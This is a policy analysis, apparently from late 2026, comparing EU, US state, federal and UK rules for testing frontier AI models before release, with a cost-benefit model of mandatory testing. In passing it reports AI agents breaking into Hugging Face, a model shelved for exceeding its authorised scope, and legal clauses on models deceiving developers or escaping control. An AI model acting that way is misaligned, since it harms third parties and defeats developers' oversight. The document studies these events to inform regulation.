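| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developer | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Developer, plus an outside auditor who checks compliance | Auditor gets all necessary materials | Audit once a year | Auditor reports, and the attorney general can seek fines |
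| US executive order and testing framework | Voluntary | Federal agencies | What the developer agrees to give | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | AISI | What the developer agrees to give | Before release | No |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | National Security Agency (NSA) | The model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release | Before release and after substantial changes | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
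| FRONTIER Act | In the House, with a redraft under way | Independent auditors | Not settled | Not settled | Commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no public text then | In dispute | Not settled | Not settled | Yes, but the company could go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Developer and registered outside evaluators | Not public | Regular reviews | Only if a federal judge agrees |

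### The European Union

The AI Act gives a regulator more power over frontier models than any other law in force. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But the developer does the testing, and the Act sets no minimum score for the model.

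A code of practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories test for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-offence and harmful manipulation. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

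The code also allows a signatory to release a model only if the signatory finds the systemic risks acceptable. This comes close to making a test result a condition of release, but the company writes the criteria for "acceptable" and decides whether the model meets them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies have defined acceptable risk poorly in their own policies.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to challenge a company's judgement by demanding documents, evaluating the model or appointing experts to do so, and asking for access to the model through the developer's servers or to its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever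 is higher.

The Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, and a developer doesn't have to wait for its approval before releasing one. In practice, the Commission will usually intervene after release, if at all. That may be soon enough for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The qualifying causes include a cyberattack by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

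A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models, applies safeguards and uses outside testers. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum amount of outside testing. A developer could probably meet the outside testing requirement by explaining that it uses outside testers only occasionally.

The developer must then follow its own framework. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model until certain safeguards pass a test, releasing the model before then breaks the law. But the company can weaken that commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue.

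By the time the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish the summary on the day of the release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand, and the state has no power to delay the launch.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which many rules on model release do not cover. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

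The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue that either way. The near misses before the break-in would be even harder to fit into the definition.

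Two further California laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the people who might do outside assessments. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees can't depend on the results.

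SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit before deploying a model. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main incentive to take part is legal. If someone sues over harm a model caused, the court can consider that the developer had an audit, though the audit does not settle the case.

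AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits covered by the law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators relaxed an independence rule. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

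New York came closer than California to forbidding dangerous releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but said it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had already agreed to changes that would align the law with California's.

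Governor Hochul signed amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, replacing the original article with one focused on transparency and reporting. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce it and can write detailed rules, so the duties may become stricter without another legislative vote.

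Illinois has the strictest requirements for outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers in Illinois to pay for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

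The auditor must have relevant experience and get access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). OpenAI's outside assessors had a weaker right to access in late 2026, since OpenAI could refuse their requests for more. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

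But these audits check the company's compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditor must evaluate whether the company substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. A company could therefore get a good report while releasing a very dangerous model, if it followed its procedures and described them accurately. The audits also aren't timed to releases. A company that released models about ten weeks apart, as OpenAI did with its last two Astra models, would release about five between audits.

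Other states may copy the audit requirement. DLA Piper reports that a new Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether independent verification organisations would work there.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The main federal arrangement comes from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

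The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", not before its public release. If those partners then spend another month with it, the government will see the model two months before ordinary customers do. The government and the developer can also choose the partners together, which gives hospitals or power companies a chance to repair flaws the model finds.

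The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that ignored the government's findings would not break the order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the August deadline and had begun discussing next steps. Conner's description of it as de facto licensing may still be right if companies feel unable to refuse, but such pressure would come with no published standard and no obvious route of appeal.

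In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements cover joint research and feedback on safety, but they don't let the center block a release.

In Britain, AISI also relies on companies' consent to test their models. eWeek reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. That access also depended on the US government. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

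A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, because an American company would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But it could have let Britain keep an untested model off its market.

Narayan has not ruled out legislation on testing, but his October plans address loss of control, the problem that the summer's accidents exposed. The government intends to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with it, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses and the review of serious ones. Including near misses would make the British reporting duty broader than California's. eWeek points out that if Britain later requires tests too, it will have to decide whether they cover only the model or also the agent built from it, with its tools, credentials and network access.

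### Bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act comes closest to making a government test a condition of release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

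The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway. The bill gives the job to the NSA partly because Gottheimer thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

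The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors and reserves government intervention for emergencies. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which a group of House Democrats opposed within hours of its publication, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines. A legal definition would give auditors a common standard, which companies' own policies don't provide.

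Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill with independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Failing a test might not meet that standard, especially if the developer could point to working safeguards.

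Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

In the Senate, negotiators led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, wrote in mid-September that the negotiators were still arguing about how much power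 the government would have and who would run the tests. Those two points determine whether the proposal would create a demanding test or a rarely used emergency power.

Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to intervene. Developers would test their own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

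According to Baker Botts, the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The American AI Security Act makes a developer wait for the NSA to finish its review, while Anthropic's draft lets the developer release the model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. An inconclusive test result could therefore delay a model under the Act but have no effect under Anthropic's draft.

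Some members of Congress want to go further than testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring report that their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, which Astra arguably already has. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems.

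Any bill that does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced in the next. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump will still have a veto. He preferred a voluntary system in his June order, so the American AI Security Act would probably need broad Republican support to become law in its present form.

### One model under three regimes

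Suppose a California company with annual revenue of $2 billion starts training a model with Astra's abilities on 1 February 2027. Its engineers begin using the model internally on 1 April. In May, tests show that the model can break into hardened browsers and take over a simulated corporate network. The company adds safeguards, but skilled testers find a jailbreak that gets past them every time. The company plans to release the model in the United States and Europe on 1 July.

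**Under California's SB 53**, the company's framework must already cover the model. The next summary to the Office of Emergency Services should include the model's internal use in April, if the company has assessed the risk. The company's options after the bad result in May depend on the framework's wording. If the company promised not to release any model while a known jailbreak defeats its safeguards, it must fix the problem, change the framework, or break the law and risk a fine of up to $1 million. If the framework only requires senior staff to consider the test results, they can still approve the release after doing so. The company publishes its report on 1 July, leaving out the details of the jailbreak for security.

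The company could also offer the federal government early access under the June order. If officials found the jailbreak and urged a delay, the company could decline.

**Under the EU's AI Act**, the company must contact the Commission much earlier, within two weeks of learning that the training run will pass the compute threshold. If it has signed the code, it brings in outside evaluators before release and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that takes its criteria seriously would probably delay the launch, but one in a hurry might decide that monitoring makes up for the jailbreak, release the model on 1 July and send the Commission a report defending that decision.

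The Commission could disagree after reading the report, evaluate the model and require the company to withdraw it. The maximum fine would be $60 million (3% of $2 billion), or 60 times the California maximum for one violation. But the evaluation takes time, and criminals could use the jailbreak meanwhile. The company could also release the model only in the United States at first. That would keep it off the European market, but an American customer could still use it to attack a European hospital.

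**Under the American AI Security Act**, if Congress had passed it unchanged, the company would have to submit the model to the NSA by 1 June to be reasonably sure of a July release. The NSA would finish its review by 1 July, or by 31 July with the extension. If the NSA found the jailbreak, it could recommend fixing it and limiting the most advanced cyber functions to approved users. The company would generally have to do both before release. This is the only one of the three regimes that would let someone outside the company hold the model back on 1 July because of a test result.

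Even this review would start too late for some dangers, since the engineers have been using the model since April. A model that the company never meant to release, like the main one in the attack on Hugging Face, might not get a review. Sixty days is enough to run many attacks on an existing cyber range, but probably not to build a new one.

The deadline could also let companies release models before the NSA finishes reviewing them. If five companies submitted models in the same month and the NSA had staff to review only three, the other two could release theirs once the deadline passed. By contrast, a new medicine in the United States stays off the market when its review runs late.

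## The argument for the strictest testing: severe harm that is hard to undo

The argument that a dangerous model should have to pass an independent test before release has five premises:

1. Models with dangerous autonomous capabilities could cause severe harm.
2. Once a developer releases such a model, the harm is hard to prevent or reverse.
3. Tests can reveal the danger in time.
4. Developers should not decide alone what to do about the results.
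5. The benefit of strict testing exceeds its cost.

If all five are true, models in this class should face the strictest tests before release. The conclusion depends on all of them. For example, if a developer could quickly undo any damage, it could release the model without such strict tests and fix problems as they appeared.

The evidence about testing given earlier only partly supports premise 3. OpenAI's own tests exposed Astra's abilities before release, but AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after it, and a test that finds no dangerous abilities proves much less than one that does. Premise 4 depends largely on how competition affects developers' judgement.

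### What changes when attacks need no experts

Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and most other organisations faced only crude automated scans. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents remove this limit. Few experts would have bothered to comb through a small firm's forgotten web addresses, old programs and archived pages, but computing is cheap enough for an agent to do it, so obscurity no longer offers much protection.

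The cost of such attacks can be roughly estimated from Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs. If only 1% of comparable attacks on real companies worked, the attacker would get into about 60 networks, possibly all in the same week. A team of experts that needed two weeks per target would take more than two years to get into 60, even if it never failed.

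Sixty break-ins may fall well short of severe harm. The danger is greater when many organisations depend on the same software or supplier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies plan for worst cases by studying past catastrophes such as NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017. By the usual estimate, NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, which is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but ten times the figure in California's law. An agent that finds its own zero-days might make such attacks possible against one widely used product after another.

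This reasoning extrapolates from a simulation, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading too much into that result. AISI, which Mathur quotes, adds that a real attacker would have to overcome the developer's safeguards, get into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

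Attacks that have already happened are better evidence. Many involve ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026 that connects several agents to whichever language model the user chooses. Its creator said it was only for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. According to an FBI notice of 13 November, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, malicious users had adopted the tool by August. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and the tool let even small groups run several campaigns at once. Attackers who used it against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

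Other reports support the claim about scale. Microsoft linked a China-aligned group to ARTEX-assisted campaigns against hundreds of organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI sounds alarm over AI hacking tool*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency says it has responded to many incidents involving such tools, including at federal agencies and critical infrastructure organisations.

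These reports are weaker evidence of severe harm than they may seem. One widely repeated figure, 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service, counts organisations whose accounts the attackers tried to enter, not confirmed breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. State-aligned groups probably already had skilled staff, so we can learn little from their campaigns about what a beginner could do. The attackers also relied mostly on leaked passwords, careless settings and similar weaknesses, according to the NCSC guidance described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

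A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November is also hard to interpret. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, and that some pension and benefit services were offline for more than 48 hours. But the government had not identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment was not a completed forensic finding. Regular payments continued.

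One case involved a skill closer to the one that put Astra in the Critical class. Google disrupted the first attack campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. So agents already carry out many real attacks in parallel, using models that are probably well behind Astra. In tests, the newest models have shown abilities that these attacks did not require. Premise 1 is only that an attacker with a model like Astra could do severe harm, which is a reasonable inference from this evidence. It is very uncertain how likely such an attack is.

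### What a developer can take back

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off. In 2026, export controls restricted who could use one company's models. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to the University of Surrey. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until the controls ended on 1 July. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model quickly, but defenders who rely on it also lose access.

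Switching off a model also does not undo the harm it has already done. Whoever stole the data of 67,000 South Koreans would still have it. An attacker can keep an exploit that the model wrote and use it without the model. The developer may also not notice in time. Some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access within three hours, but after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, OpenAI took four days to connect the break-in to its own agents.

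Closing accounts works poorly against attackers who use stolen access keys. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents hunting for other people's keys to commercial AI models and using the stolen keys to pay for more searches. If a developer blocks one key, the attackers may switch to another.

A developer cannot shut down an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies. ARTEX is ordinary software, not a model, but it shows how little a withdrawal can achieve at that point. Its creator took down the original on 8 October after reports of abuse, but modified and archived copies remained available, along with a commercial edition. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though this count does not distinguish between criminals and legitimate testers.

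Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for open-weight release than for hosted access. A regulator could reasonably accept more uncertainty about a hosted model if the developer has shown how quickly it detects and stops misuse. Before an open-weight release, the regulator should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

### If open models will catch up anyway

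Holding back a model may seem pointless if people can soon download an equally capable one. GLM-5.2 had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model AISI had tested by June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder adds that open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

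If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one sometime that year. But AISI made its comparison before Astra's release, and past gaps are a poor guide to how long other developers will take to match an unusually large jump.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. If a browser maker repairs a flaw in December and users install the update, a model released in March can't exploit it on their computers. The repair also protects against every later model that would have found the same flaw.

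But this reply works only if defenders have the stronger model, or its findings, in the meantime. Suppose an open equivalent will arrive in five months whatever the first developer does. If a two-month test keeps the new model from everyone, defenders get only three months with it before the open model arrives. Releasing it immediately would give defenders the full five months, but any attacker who could get past the safeguards would have it for just as long. Giving trusted defenders access during the test would preserve most of their head start.

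Part of the objection still holds. A hospital that takes a year to install repairs gains little from a five-month head start. A national law also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights online, and the attackers the FBI studied already preferred Chinese models. Testing can provide time for repairs, but it probably can't permanently keep the ability from attackers.

### When testing is worth its cost

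Let *C* be the cost of the delay that testing causes, including the defensive use people lose while they wait. Let *L* be the loss the model might cause, *p* the probability that it causes this loss without the test, and *r* the share of that risk the test removes. The test prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth doing when that amount exceeds *C*. The break-even probability is

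*p* = *C* / (*rL*)

The second column of the table gives the break-even probability for losses of different sizes if the delay costs $300 million and the test removes half the risk (*r* = 0.5). The probabilities in the third column are five times as high, which is the result if either the delay costs $1.5 billion or the test removes only a tenth of the risk.

| Possible loss | Break-even probability | With a delay five times as costly, or a test a fifth as effective |
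|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 60% | Never worth it |
| $10 billion | 6% | 30% |
| $50 billion | 1.2% | 6% |
| $500 billion | 0.12% | 0.6% |

The test is worth its cost if the model has more than about a 1 in 83 chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but someone who has seen a model break into hardened systems unaided could reasonably think it is that high. For a $1 billion loss, the chance would have to be above 60%. Few models are likely to be that dangerous, and a developer that believed its model was one of them would already have good reason to withhold it.

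The main reason to reserve the strictest testing for the most dangerous capabilities is the cost of delaying harmless models. If a law delayed 40 models a year at a cost of $300 million each, and only four were dangerous, the delays would cost $12 billion a year, including $10.8 billion for harmless models. A cheap screen that clears most of the 36 harmless models makes the law much easier to justify.

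The figures are illustrative. A delay could cost well under $300 million, because the developer can keep selling its older model while it waits and much of the new model's revenue is only postponed. It could also cost much more if the new model is valuable in medicine or industry. Even a $10 million test would add only about 3% to the $300 million cost.

One model can contribute to many separate attacks, so for repeated losses *p* in the formula should be the expected number of losses, not the probability of one. If each attack causes $1 billion in losses, the break-even point is 0.6 expected attacks. A widely used hacking agent might plausibly exceed that even if no single attack was likely.

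The formula should also count only the harm that the model adds. If criminals would carry out the same attack with another model, delaying this one does not prevent it. If an open equivalent arrives after five months, the benefit of testing is limited to the harm prevented during those months, plus any later harm prevented by repairs made in that time.

Some losses also have no market price. If a regulator values each prevented death at $10 million, an attack that kills 5,000 people counts as a $50 billion loss, and the break-even probability is again 1.2%. People who reject such prices can still use the formula to ask what chance of 5,000 deaths they would accept to avoid the delay.

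### What defenders lose by waiting

A fixed cost of $300 million may badly understate what defenders lose. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. In Britain, the government pilot Project DROMOS used frontier AI to find hundreds of potential issues in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Chichester, an NCSC official quoted by Expert Insights, said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

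OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps before attackers exploit them. OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to use, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. Attackers already have usable models, and defenders can't repair flaws that nobody has found. If compulsory testing delays a new model by two months, some organisations may suffer attacks that the model would have helped them prevent.

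These losses can be as severe as the ones the test is meant to prevent. Suppose the delay creates a 0.5% chance that attackers cause a $50 billion disaster through a flaw that defenders would otherwise have repaired. Adding that expected loss of $250 million to the $300 million cost raises the break-even probability from 1.2% to 2.2%.

A larger possible loss no longer makes the test much easier to justify, because it also makes the delay more costly. For a $500 billion loss, the break-even probability is 1.12%, more than nine times the figure in the table. The break-even probability can't fall below 1% however large the loss is. That minimum is the 0.5% chance of a disaster due to the delay, divided by the half of the risk that the test removes. So a supporter of strict testing can't answer the defenders just by pointing to how terrible an attack could be.

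How much a delay harms defenders depends on what else holds them back. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that organisations can't use AI as freely as attackers do, because a mistake might break their own systems. Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that some of the hardest problems for defenders are organisational, such as approval chains that need a human signature and purchasing rules that keep them from adopting a new defence within two to four weeks.

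Most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak passwords and people's mistakes, according to the NCSC's review. An organisation that has not changed its default passwords can do so without Astra, and would probably lose little by waiting two months for the newest model.

Companies that make browsers and operating systems could lose much more, because they have the staff to act on new findings and each repair protects everyone who installs it. OpenAI researchers used Daybreak Red, a version of the company's technology specialised for authorised security research, to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 component. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of its protective layers. Withholding a stronger model from these companies for two months could leave hundreds of millions of people exposed for longer.

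### Early access for defenders

Developers can reduce this drawback by giving selected defenders a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it restricted tightly. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that a growing list of financial firms had access by June 2026.

OpenAI chose wider access with its Daybreak programme. At launch, Daybreak had three levels, including one for general use and one for vetted security work, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. TechInformed reports that OpenAI plans to extend vetted access to federal, state and local governments, companies that protect many customers, and smaller providers of critical infrastructure. OpenAI argues that limiting such models to a small approved group would leave too many defenders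 without them.

The disagreement between the two companies is partly about theft. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance every month that someone steals its account. The chance of at least one theft in a month is then about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. A stolen account is much less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can monitor the account and close it, but a thief who has it for a day may have time to develop an exploit.

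Limiting access to a few organisations has drawbacks too. Large banks and security companies are easy to vet, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer that selects participants also gains influence over its customers' competitors, since a bank with early access can repair its systems before a rival does. An independent body could instead choose participants by how many people their repairs would protect.

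Safeguards may also hinder vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from frontier models. Days after OpenAI announced Astra's delay, it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of the older Sol model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced wider access for security companies on the same day. Defenders therefore still had a useful model during Astra's delay, although Sol is substantially less capable than Astra at difficult work, judging by the two models' results on Zero Energy.

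Early access also creates a risk once flaws are repaired. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Models can already do some of this work, as Astra's 39% success rate on recently disclosed V8 flaws suggests. Releasing many repairs at once could make things worse, at least for a while, for organisations that are slow to update. Software makers may therefore need to prioritise the worst flaws and give critical infrastructure time to install the updates before publishing the details.

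Despite these drawbacks, early access can strengthen the case for strict testing. In the earlier example, suppose early access lowers the chance that the delay causes a $50 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%, but stolen accounts mean that testing removes only 40% of the risk instead of 50%. The break-even probability falls from 2.2% to 1.75%. If thefts meant that testing removed only 20% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 3.5%, and early access would do more harm than good. A developer should therefore start with a small group and expand it only while it can detect and close stolen accounts quickly.

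Early access is already a limited release, so some testing has to come first. The developer should at least know what the model can do in an attack, and whether it tends to go beyond its instructions, before giving it to outside defenders. Testers could then spend the following weeks trying to break the public safeguards while software makers use the model to fix flaws. This order would give the most useful defenders a head start without making them wait for the full test.

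For open-weight models, a developer could give defenders hosted access before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days may be enough to run existing tests, but it gives defenders little time to use the model to find flaws and then install the fixes. For a model with Astra's abilities, the hosted period would probably have to last months, and the developer would need to be willing to keep the weights private if the tests went badly.

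## Whether developers can be left to decide

Developers know their own models best, which is a good reason to let them decide when a model is ready. But the people who gain from an early release are often not the people it could hurt. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, while the developer keeps the revenue from the early release.

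Suppose two months of testing would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, and the developer would pay for a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. If waiting costs the developer $300 million, mostly in sales lost to a rival, it is $200 million better off releasing at once, although the public would be much better off if it waited. If a rule makes the rival wait too, the developer keeps most of those sales, and waiting might cost it only $80 million, less than the $100 million it would save. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for compulsory tests that it would not run if its rivals didn't have to.

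In early December, Altman described the competition as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He didn't know whether Anthropic's methods were safe, and he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. A company that can't see how careful its rivals are may assume they are careless and rush its own work. Days later, Pachocki proposed that all developers commit to common limits on their models' capability until researchers can better understand and monitor the models, as Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports.

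Shareholders may add to the pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading that month, and OpenAI plans to go public eventually, though it ruled this out for 2026 on safety grounds.

The developer also sets the threshold and judges whether its model has reached it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous passage of its policy in its own favour. Its reading may have been right, but the policy gave nobody outside the company authority to overrule it.

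### The record of pauses and promises

The best evidence for self-regulation is that companies have accepted setbacks to be careful. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. OpenAI said its stricter safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026).

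Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also held back the full release of a new model that it considered too dangerous for the public, according to Tech.eu.

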